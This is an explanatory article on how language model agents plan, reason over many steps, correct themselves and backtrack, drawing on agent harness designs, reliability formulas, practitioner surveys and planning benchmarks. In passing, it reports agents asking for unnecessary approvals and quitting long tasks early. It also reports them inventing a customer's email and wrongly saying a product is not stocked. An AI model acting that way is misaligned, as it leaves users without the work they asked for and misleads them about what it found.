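# Planning, multi-step reasoning, self-correction and backtracking in language model agents

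## What planning, multi-step reasoning, self-correction and backtracking mean in a language model agent

A language model agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by taking actions and reading the result of each one. The language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting what comes next. On its own it can only write, so the agent connects it to tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser, which let its text run programs, change files or send messages. These agents repair software, operate computers and carry out scientific analyses, and a single task can take hundreds of steps.

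Four abilities help a language model agent complete tasks with many steps. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions or subgoals that should reach the goal, before carrying them out. Multi-step reasoning means reaching a conclusion through several intermediate ones, each based on those before it. Self-correction means finding and fixing errors in the model's own output. Backtracking means abandoning the current line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point to try another. Researchers disagree about how well current models do these things and whether they learn them from human text or from later training. Some of this disagreement arises because researchers use the terms differently.

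### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the cycle runs inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model reads the prompt and writes either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model writes a final message. The model receives all its earlier work, including mistakes, as text in the prompt. When the prompt grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

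*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides such a run into steps, each with a thought, an action and an observation. The thought is text the model writes for itself, the action is sent to a tool, and the observation is what the tool returns. The pattern dates from *ReAct* (2022), which added free text to the set of things an agent may do, so that a model could reason between actions. A thought changes only what the model reads next, not anything in the outside world.

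*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the harness often limits the length of the tasks a system can complete, and that the same model finishes longer tasks in a better harness. An agent's success is therefore weak evidence of what the model can do alone. For example, if the harness reruns the tests after every edit, the agent will recover from errors that the model might never have checked for on its own.

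Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a billing program because one of its tests fails. The program should take 10% off any order of $60 or more. The test submits an order for two $30 items. The total should be $54, but the program returns $60.

### Planning and reasoning over several steps

The agent runs the test, sees the wrong total and writes a plan to read the test, find the code that applies the discount, change it, and then run all the other tests. Codex gives the model a tool for recording and updating such a plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. A repair can fail in planning or in execution. The agent might leave the other tests out of its plan and so miss what its edit breaks elsewhere, or it might plan well and then edit the wrong line.

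Chen and colleagues describe a range of agents, from those that commit to a complete plan at the start to those that choose one step, observe the result and plan again. A complete plan keeps the steps consistent with each other, but it fails when the environment isn't what the agent expected. The agent in the billing example plans partly in advance and partly as it goes, because it cannot know which line to change until it has read the code.

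Two items at $30 make $60, and the discount should apply from $60 upwards. The code checks whether the subtotal is *greater than* 60, and 60 is not greater than 60, so the program skips the discount and returns the full price. This is multi-step reasoning, and the model can do all of it in a single thought once the file is in its prompt. In this field, "step" can therefore mean either one inference in a reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) or one full turn of the agent loop, which may contain pages of such inferences.

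### Three settings of self-correction

In a real run, the model would probably not reach that explanation directly. It might first write that the order contains one item, so the subtotal is $30. Two sentences later, it might return to the test, write that the quantity is two, and change the subtotal to $60. This is unprompted self-correction within one reasoning trace.

The model can also correct itself in a second answer. For example, the agent says it has finished, the user asks it to review its work, and the model rereads its change and writes a revised version. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang et al., 2024), a survey of earlier research, calls this post-hoc correction and distinguishes it from correction during generation. In its full form, post-hoc correction consists of a first response, feedback on it, and a refined response, all of which the same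 model may write.

The remaining setting is an environment that returns results. Suppose the model decides that the discount rate is at fault and writes that the rate file should hold 0.10 instead of 10. The agent edits the file and runs the tests. The failing test still returns $60, and another test, which used to pass, now fails. A $100 order that should cost $90 comes out at $99.90, because the code divides the rate by 100 and 0.10 is already a fraction. The model can see this error in the test output without having to reread its own reasoning.

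Self-corrections also differ in where the evidence of an error comes from. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) uses the term intrinsic self-correction for a model that corrects itself without any external or human feedback. External feedback comes from people, other models, tools or sources of knowledge. The correction of the quantity in the billing example was intrinsic, and the failed tests were external feedback. When a model is asked for a second answer, the correction can be either, depending on the wording of the request. "Please review your work" doesn't indicate whether the first answer was right, but "That is wrong, try again" does. An experimenter who sends the second message only after wrong answers is giving the model information about the correct answer. Kamoi and colleagues call this oracle information and regard experiments that use the correct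 answer in this way as unrealistic, since a deployed system would not have it.

Kamoi and colleagues put models fine-tuned for correction in a separate category. But if intrinsic correction is defined only by the information available to the model while it corrects, these models still correct intrinsically, because training has changed their weights without adding any new information about the answer being corrected.

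*Building effective agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, says it is crucial for agents to get "ground truth" from the environment at each step, and that programming suits them partly because test results provide this feedback. But tests can reveal only the errors they check for. If the billing program had come without a test for the $100 order, the agent would have had no sign that the rate file was damaged.

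### Backtracking in text and rollback in the world

The model backtracks when, after the failed tests, it writes that the rate cannot be the cause, drops that explanation and goes back to the code that decides whether a discount applies. The abandoned reasoning normally stays in the prompt, so the model goes back only in the sense that it continues from an earlier assumption.

Studies define backtracking differently. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) counts a step as backtracking only if the model explicitly abandons a failed line and turns to an alternative. It classes checking a result as verification and proposing an intermediate target as subgoal setting. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) has a looser definition that includes revisiting earlier stages to explore alternatives or correct mistakes. The repaired quantity in the billing example would count as backtracking only under the looser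 definition, because the model fixed a number and continued along the same line. Two studies could therefore report different rates of backtracking for the same traces.

After backtracking, the model has given up its theory about the rate, but the rate file still holds 0.10. If the agent now repairs the comparison, the program will take a tenth of a percent off every qualifying order. The agent also needs a rollback, which restores the environment to an earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) explains why rollback is harder than backtracking. A harness can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier point, because the context is only data, but it can restore the outside world only in part. The paper sorts actions by how fully they can be undone. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file can be undone exactly by deleting it. Sending an email can't be undone,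 though a correction can partly make up for it. Deleting the only copy of some data can't be remedied at all.

Working systems have these limits. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) restores some simulated environments by resetting them and replaying the actions up to the checkpoint, a method that does not work on an email server. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, the user can restore the files, the conversation or both. The billing agent needs its files restored and its conversation kept, because the conversation contains the evidence that the rate was never the problem. Claude Code tracks only the changes that the agent makes with its file-editing tools. If the agent had changed the rate with a shell command, restoring the files would have left the wrong rate in place.

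### Why long tasks make recovery valuable

A short calculation shows what recovery is worth. Let *p* be the chance that a single step is right and *n* the number of steps, and assume that errors are independent, so that one error makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that every step succeeds is

*p*^*n*

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, 100 steps all succeed 36.6% of the time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the chance that every step succeeds falls below one half at 69 steps.

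Now let the agent catch and repair a share *r* of its errors at once, before the next step. A step does lasting harm only if it goes wrong and the repair fails too, so the chance of getting through becomes

(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))^*n*

With *r* = 0.8 the chance of lasting harm per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and 100 steps succeed 81.9% of the time. The formula gives these values for other lengths:

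| Steps | No repair | Half of errors repaired | 80% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 95.1% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 77.8% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 60.6% | 81.9% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 36.7% | 67.0% |

Repairing errors barely changes the success rate over 10 steps but makes it five times as high over 200. Sinha and colleagues rearrange the first formula to find the task length at which the success rate drops to a chosen value *s*, which is roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). For a success rate of one half, repairing four in five errors increases that length from 69 steps to 347.

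The second formula also assumes that checking does no harm. If the agent spoils a correct step with probability *f* by trying to repair it, the success rate per step is *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*r*. If the same agent, which catches 80% of its errors, also spoils one correct step in a hundred, it succeeds over 100 steps only 30.2% of the time, which is worse than if it never checked. Correct steps so outnumber wrong ones that, even with this low rate of false alarms, the agent spoils more steps than it repairs. This is one reason it matters whether a correction is based on a failed test or only on the model's review of its own work.

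The independence assumption does not hold in practice, and it can fail in either direction. Rahman and colleagues found that in software tasks a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Hard tasks may explain part of that gap, because they produce more errors throughout. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long chains of calls to software services, found more success than independence predicts. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single tasks, which predicts about 35% for a chain of 20, but it completed 72.7%. Some of the surplus comes from the grading, which does not require a chained run to pass every intermediate check again.

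Wang and colleagues offer a model that drops the assumption that repair is immediate. In their model, a run is clean, contaminated or failed. They illustrate it with assumed rather than measured numbers: each step contaminates a clean run with probability 3%, and a contaminated run fails for good with probability 5% per step unless it recovers first. When they raise the chance of recovery per step from zero to 25%, the share of runs that have not failed after 100 steps rises from about 10% to about 60%. The model fits the billing agent better than *p*^*n* does, because under that formula the run would count as a failure from the moment the agent edited the wrong file.

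### Training stages and the question of origin

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, much of it written by people. The result is called a base model. Some developers then add mid-training, which continues the same training on selected data, often with many examples of worked reasoning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has no fixed place in this order, but it often supplies the examples for supervised fine-tuning.

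Rahman and colleagues used several of these methods to train Scout, a small model that finds errors in the records of agents' runs. They began with a model that already wrote reasoning traces. Human annotators had marked each step in the records as correct or incorrect, and a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote reasons that fitted those marks. Scout first learned to imitate these analyses. Then, during reinforcement learning, it wrote four analyses of each run, and training favoured those whose verdicts matched the annotators' marks.

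When a finished model backtracks, any of these training stages could be responsible. To trace the behavior's origin, it is best to ask what the base model could already do before the later stages began. This question has three possible answers, illustrated here with the moment when the billing agent gives up on the rate file.

The base model may lack the behaviour entirely and keep adjusting the rate however often it is shown the failed tests. Reinforcement learning would then have nothing to reward, and the behaviour would have to come from examples. The behaviour may instead be present but rare, so that the base model changes course in, say, one attempt in a thousand. Reinforcement learning can then make it more common, because it can reward even a single success. Or the base model may have the separate skills but not combine them. It answers no when asked whether the new test results fit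 the theory about the rate, and it names the comparison when asked for other possible causes, but it does not go from one step to the other unprompted. Later training would then teach the model when to use skills it already has, and whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

These answers are hard to tell apart by experiment. Studies that use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, because it might still appear with more attempts. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) found that a small amount of fine-tuning on behaviours such as verification and backtracking let models that had initially lacked them gain much more from reinforcement learning. The examples may have supplied something missing, but a little training could also be expected to have this effect if the behaviours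 were already present in rare or partial form. The label "base model" can also mislead. If the developer mid-trained the model on worked solutions before releasing it, backtracking in its output does not show that ordinary human text was enough to teach the behaviour.

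## Which abilities agent designers say they need

Designers describe what they need from a model in guides, product announcements, interviews and surveys. In its guide to building agents, published in December 2024 and updated since, Anthropic wrote that agents were coming into use as models got better at understanding complex inputs, reasoning and planning, using tools reliably, and recovering from errors. Recovery from errors is the only form of self-correction on this list, which doesn't specifically include finding mistakes by rereading one's own work.

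### Leaving an ability to the model or building it into the harness

Anthropic separates workflows from agents. In a workflow, the developer's code sets the order of the steps and calls the model at set points, while in an agent, the model decides what to do next. A developer could have repaired the billing program with a workflow that runs the tests, sends any failure to the model, applies the model's proposed edit, runs the tests again and restores the files if a new test fails. The model would still have to find the faulty comparison, but the code would handle the planning, checking and rollback.

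Designers can make this choice for each ability separately. For example, an agent may plan freely while its harness forces a test after every edit. Anthropic recommends the simplest system that works, which means workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Agents cost more and their errors can compound, so designers often keep some controls in the harness, such as a maximum number of iterations.

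A change to the harness can also remove an error that looks like a weakness of the model. Anthropic's engineers built a programming agent for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. After the agent moved to another folder, the model made mistakes with relative file paths, which give a file's location from the current folder. The engineers changed the tool to require full paths, and the model then used it without error. They spent more time improving the tools than the overall prompt.

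### What developers promised and warned about in November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic promote their newest models for hard work in general. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for a customer's hardest projects, and Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, recommends Fable for the hardest knowledge work and coding problems. The claim closest to planning is about Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor at less than a third of the cost, and 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. OpenAI added that Fable's results leave out nine tasks that used a fallback model. Scores for finished work don't distinguish better planning from fewer mistakes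 along the way.

The companies' instructions to customers are more specific and describe faults. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns that the model sometimes ends its turn before finishing a long task, for example by listing what remains, offering to continue, or stopping at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. Anthropic suggests asking for persistence in the standing instructions. It also gives advice for agents that start more helper agents than a task needs and for agents that ask for unnecessary approvals.

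The model stops early more often at low and medium "effort", a setting that controls how much it thinks and also affects how many tool calls it makes. Anthropic recommends high effort for long unattended runs and reports that this setting already provides most of the gain in capability. The next level up raised scores on Anthropic's internal coding tests only slightly and used many more tokens, the small units of text that models read and write.

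新浪科技's *GPT-6.2 官方使用指南来了！8 段提示词，建议抄作业* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina, translates parts of OpenAI's two prompting guides for GPT-6.2. When a request is unclear, Astra may propose a next step and then stop. OpenAI offers a prompt that tells the model to continue as long as it has an authorised step to take, and to pause only for a major change of scope, a real obstacle, a question the user must decide, or a destructive or irreversible action. Another prompt tells it to make reasonable assumptions that it can later withdraw. To follow these instructions, a model must judge which of its actions it could undo, an ability missing from Anthropic's 2024 list.

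Both companies want the model to check its work, but not too much. In one prompt, OpenAI tells the model to compare its result with every requirement before declaring the task finished, and in another it tells the model not to question itself repeatedly. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* covers over-verification and self-correction for Claude Opus 5, and early stopping and code verification for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Instructions that suit one model may therefore be wrong for another.

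Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that early testers also met some of these problems, complaining of unproductive loops and of tasks that ended too soon. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, and acknowledged that it could still improve the user experience. A model that loops or quits too early has misjudged whether continuing with the same approach will help, and backtracking requires the same judgement.

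Companies have reason to advertise their models' strengths but little reason to invent faults, so their warnings are better evidence than their promises. The warnings are still weak evidence of how common the faults are, because the companies write "sometimes" instead of giving a rate.

Newer models have also changed what designers put in the harness. OpenAI published *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* (2026) quotes Eric Provencher of OpenAI as saying that very specific guidance, which used to help, can now make results worse. Anthropic similarly advises customers to review prompts and harnesses they wrote for earlier models.

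The companies have also restricted how a harness may edit the model's context. If a harness changes an earlier message, OpenAI's interface discards the model's previous reasoning, so the model may repeat finished work. Anthropic's interface may reject the request. A designer who wants the harness to clean up a failed attempt by rewriting the conversation has to work around these rules.

### What the main design patterns demand of a model

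*ReAct* introduced a pattern in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. This pattern leaves most of the work to the model. The model doesn't need a complete plan, but it has to keep track of the goal over many results, detect when a result contradicts what it predicted, and recognise when the task is done. The basic loop has no other way to catch an unexpected result that the model misses.

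Other designs have the model write the whole plan before carrying it out. The planner must then take each tool's requirements into account and predict what the environment will return. But a person or a program can inspect the plan before the agent changes anything, and a cheaper model may be able to execute it. The design still needs a way to detect when a step has gone wrong and send the task back to the planner. When the developer writes the plan, the result is what Anthropic calls prompt chaining, in which each model call works on the output of the previous one. The model has to do each step well but doesn't have to choose the steps, and code can check the intermediate results.

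In an orchestrator-worker design, a central model divides the task, hands the parts to other models and combines their results. Anthropic recommends this for tasks whose parts nobody can list in advance, such as a software change that may affect any number of files. Each worker gets a shorter task, which lowers its risk of accumulating errors. The orchestrator's job is harder because it must judge whether to delegate at all, find parts that are independent enough to separate, give each worker the information it needs, and resolve contradictions between their results. In guidance translated by 新浪科技, OpenAI suggests telling Codex to use subagents "if needed", which leaves the decision to delegate to the model.

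The remaining pattern pairs a generator with an evaluator. One model call writes a response, another criticises it, and the harness repeats the exchange. Anthropic gives two signs that a task suits this design. A person's comments demonstrably improve the response, and the model can produce such comments itself. The second condition is harder to meet. If the same model plays both roles and has no tests or tools, the arrangement is intrinsic self-correction, even with two separate calls. The harness can guarantee that a review takes place, but the model's ability to recognise errors limits the quality of that review.

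Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) says that sequential, parallel and evaluator-optimizer workflows cover the vast majority of production uses, a judgement based on the company's work with dozens of teams. The developer can do most of the planning in sequential and parallel workflows.

### What practitioners reported in 2025

The best independent evidence of what designers choose comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use, though some questions had fewer answers.

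Most of these systems had little autonomy. Among the 60 with data on this question, 68% ran for no more than about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. The 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points even if the sample had been random, but the researchers recruited participants through professional networks, an online course and industry events.

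Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed used structured workflows. In one, an agent that handled insurance approvals always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. The agent worked out how to complete each part, but people had set the order. Only one team let its agent explore without constraints, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automated checks. Teams said they limited the number of steps because problems were complex, the model's plans varied from run to run, and long runs took too much time.

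Designers also built recovery into the environment around the agent. Some agents could read a company's systems but not change them, so their mistakes left nothing to roll back. An engineer received the agent's report and decided what to do.

Few teams tried to train the missing abilities into a model. Fourteen of the 20 used models as the developer supplied them and relied on prompts. Five used supervised fine-tuning at least some of the time, and one used a model trained with reinforcement learning. The teams said that training takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Most designers therefore depend on the model's developer for planning and error recovery, and work around whatever is missing. Upgrading the model doesn't always help, because prompts and harnesses are tailored to a particular model. Some teams kept old models running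 because a newer one would have broken their agent.

Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the chief difficulty. They base this on a survey question in which 38% of practitioners put "core technical performance" first, a broader category that also includes robustness and the ability to scale. Compliance came first for 17% and governance for 3%.

The interviews also show why Anthropic's advice to check progress against the environment is hard to follow outside programming. An AI agent used in insurance may get no sign of a mistake until it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. Of the 31 practitioners who described how they evaluate their agents, 74% relied on people to check the output.

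These answers describe agents built on models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are well over a year old. Anthropic and OpenAI now write guidance for long unattended runs, so designers may have since relaxed the ten-step limits. But some teams also limited steps for control and speed, and better models would not remove those reasons.

### A hierarchy of abilities from failed tasks

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, asked which missing abilities make agents fail. They had models act as customer support staff for a simulated online shop that sells computer parts. The models could search and change records of customers, orders, products and support tickets, with no limit on tool calls. People with customer support experience wrote the 150 tasks, and a language model graded the results against detailed human-written instructions. The researchers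 then sorted the failures into five levels.

| Level | What it requires | A failure the researchers describe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool use | Calling the right tool with the right inputs | Nova 1 Pro entered "gold", a loyalty tier, as a customer's ID |
| 2. Planning | Dividing a task into steps and ordering them | Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium searched for orders by product name without first looking up the product ID that the tool needed |
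| 3. Adaptability | Changing approach when results show that it is failing | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max searched for "Vortex Labs", missed the database's "VortexLabs", and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards |
| 4. Groundedness | Keeping to the facts in the context | Kimi K2 Turbo searched orders from August 2024, although its instructions gave the date as September 2025 |
| 5. Common sense | Inferring what the instructions leave unsaid | GPT-5 took a customer's mention of the name on her account as a request to change it |

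The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 61% of the tasks, and GPT-5 completed 57%. Weaker models failed mostly at the first two levels, while the strongest failed mostly at the last two. Newer models had improved quickly. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, completed 40%, up from 19% for its predecessor. All of these models are now about a year old.

The third level is closest to what Anthropic calls recovery from errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got an empty result for "Vortex Labs", but it reasoned that this was unexpected and searched by product name instead. On another task it invented a customer's email address, which is a failure at the fourth level, but it recovered after the search failed and found the customer by other details.

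The evidence for the order of the levels is weaker than the evidence for the failures themselves. Ritchie and colleagues derived the order by reading failed runs, and they leave counting the failures at each level to future work. The tasks may also account for part of the order. A model that cannot retrieve the support tickets cannot misread them, so weak models have few chances to fail at common sense. The researchers work for Surge AI, which supplies the simulated shop, so they have an interest in showing that it exposes important weaknesses.

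The results also depend on the tools. A search function that ignored spaces would have hidden the failure to adapt, just as full file paths removed the errors in Anthropic's programming agent.

The boundaries between the levels are also debatable, which affects the finding that strong models have largely mastered planning. In one task, GPT-5 had to identify customers who play video games. It searched all of August's orders day by day and then looked up each product, when it could have started from the gaming categories. The researchers count this as a failure of common sense, but it is a planning failure under Sinha and colleagues' definition, which covers the choice of steps.

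## Tests of planning and of carrying out a plan

People can disagree about what counts as a planning failure in customer service tasks. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, avoid this problem by describing tasks so precisely that a program can check any proposed plan.

### How a program checks a plan

A formal planning task consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it solves the task if each action's preconditions hold when the agent takes it and the goal holds at the end. Researchers usually write these tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), with the actions defined in one file and the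 objects, initial state and goal in another.

In Blocksworld, a classic planning problem, a hand moves blocks around a table one at a time. It can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it, and it can put the block on the table or on another block that has nothing on top. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

The two parts of this goal interfere with each other. If the agent moves C out of the way and immediately puts A on B, the first part is done, but B can't go onto C until A comes off again. The agent avoids this by building the tower from the bottom:

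| Action | What must hold first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lift C off A | Nothing on C, hand empty | Hand holds C, nothing on A |
| Put C on the table | Hand holds C | C on the table, hand empty |
| Lift B | Nothing on B, hand empty | Hand holds B |
| Put B on C | Hand holds B, nothing on C | B on C, hand empty |
| Lift A | Nothing on A, hand empty | Hand holds A |
| Put A on B | Hand holds A, nothing on B | A on B, goal reached |

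A validator is a program that goes through a plan in this way, checking each action's preconditions, updating the facts and comparing the final state with the goal. It would reject a plan that began by lifting A, because C is still on top. It would accept any sequence that follows the rules and reaches the goal, so a model doesn't have to match a reference answer.

### The argument that language models cannot plan

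In *PlanBench* (2022), Valmeekam and colleagues adapted such tasks into a benchmark for language models. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues gave OpenAI's models 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. GPT-4, the best of them, solved 34.3% after seeing one worked example, and GPT-3 solved 1%. Across all the domains they tested, about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on 1,000 solved problems raised its score only to about 20%.

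The researchers also gave the actions and objects misleading names without changing the rules, a version they call Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4's score fell to 4.3%. Renaming does not affect a classical planner, a program that searches through possible sequences of actions.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) concluded in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that models were retrieving approximate matches to plans in their training text. They reasoned that the names should not have mattered if GPT-4 had worked from the rules. They also argued that a model can't be carrying out a search whose length depends on the problem, because it takes the same time to produce each token however hard the problem is. In their experiments, models were no better at checking solutions than at producing them. They therefore proposed that a model should suggest plans and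 an external verifier should test them, returning criticisms until a plan passes.

They explained more favourable findings by distinguishing knowledge about planning from plans that work. A model can list the usual steps of a wedding because many people have written about weddings, but nobody then uses a validator to check whether one step makes a later one impossible.

The renaming result was strong evidence about GPT-4, but a later model could pass the same test. The argument from computing time covers more models, but only those that answer directly, because a model that writes a longer reasoning trace for a harder problem spends more computation on it. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that asking for intermediate steps changes the original problem.

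Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on the same Blocksworld problems. It solved 97.8% of them, 52.8% of the Mystery version, and 37.3% when the names were random strings. On 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%. Given 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a complete but wrong plan for 54. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), by the same group, describes reasoning models as much better generators of plans that are still fallible and benefit from a verifier.

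### Newer models against classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) has since tested much stronger models on much harder tasks. It used 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some tasks had solutions of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and the validator VAL checked its plans.

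Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. GPT-5 solved 205, and LAMA, an older planner, solved 204. Among earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

The researchers then replaced every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5 dropped to 152 and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, dropped from 157 to 93. The table shows tasks solved out of 45 in each domain. The last column shows whether Gemini identified the domain in its reasoning traces after the names were replaced.

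| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | Domain recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Childsnack | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Floortile | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 | No |
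| Transport | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 | |

Gemini's lead comes from four domains, and Scorpion Maidu is ahead in the other four. Language models did best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches to children with allergies. They did worst in Rovers, where several vehicles on another planet must divide the work of collecting samples and sending data. The three classical planners would have solved 253 tasks if the best one for each domain had been chosen in hindsight.

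A lead of 11 tasks is also too small to establish a ranking. Making the names meaningless is unlikely to make the tasks easier, yet Gemini's score in Transport rose from 30 to 34 with meaningless names, so differences of a few tasks per domain are probably due to chance. Chance can't explain the much larger change since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1.

Recognising a domain could let a model recall a known method for it, even when the tasks are new. Corrêa and colleagues tested this by comparing the domains that Gemini recognised with those it didn't. After the renaming, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recall therefore doesn't explain most of its success. However, this check relies on what Gemini wrote, and the network may have used a resemblance that doesn't appear in the trace.

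The models also use far more computing power. The classical planners run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. A classical planner is usually the better choice for a task already written in PDDL, while a language model is more useful when the task is described only in ordinary words.

Plans in this study had to be valid but not the shortest possible. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and built the goal from scratch, even when part of a tower was already right. Finding a shortest plan is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage at it.

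Results for later models are less reliable. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of PlanBench problems in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. Gemini 3 Flash solved 96.8% to 99.2% of each set. GPT-5.4 solved 7.3% to 49.3%, but 90% to 100% when it translated the problems into PDDL for a classical planner to solve.

GPT-5.4's unaided scores are suspiciously low, given that the older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same sets. The cause might be a setting that limited GPT-5.4's reasoning, or it might be the grading. The researchers graded the answers with GPT-5-mini instead of a validator, and its score for the same GPT-5.4 answers varied by 6 to 10 percentage points between gradings. Neither this study nor that of Corrêa and colleagues covers the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November 2026.

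### Whether planning is one ability

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, looked for separate abilities that could explain uneven scores. They put 1,040 questions about planning tasks to small open models from three families, none with more than 27 billion parameters. Some questions concerned a single action, such as whether the hand in Blocksworld can lift block A now. Others concerned all possible sequences of actions, such as whether any sequence could make a given fact true, or which facts must hold at some point in every successful plan. In the Blocksworld example, one such fact is that A is free of other blocks.

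The researchers fitted statistical models from educational testing, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The version they preferred has two abilities and gives the chance of a correct answer as

σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the question's difficulties, and σ turns each difference into a probability. Because the probabilities are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

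Larger models and longer reasoning traces improved the ability to handle single actions but barely changed the ability to judge what is possible overall. A harness that had the models keep lists of states to explore, states already visited and dead ends didn't raise overall accuracy for seven of the eight models that could use it. The case for exactly two abilities is weaker, since assuming two abilities predicted 86.1% of held-out answers, only slightly more than the 84.7% predicted by assuming one. The strongest models might not show the same split. The split does fit o1-preview's trouble with impossible goals, because recognising that a goal is impossible means judging every possible sequence of actions and not just the next action.

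### Planning with tools

Agents seldom receive their tasks in PDDL. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests planning from requests in ordinary language, with 4,209 cases in 22 domains, some including images or video. In 1,109 cases, the model writes a complete plan with all its tool calls before any are run. In another 900, it sees part of a run, including tool results, and chooses the next one to three actions. The remaining cases include irrelevant tools (1,500), a broken tool that the task needs (300) or an impossible task (400).

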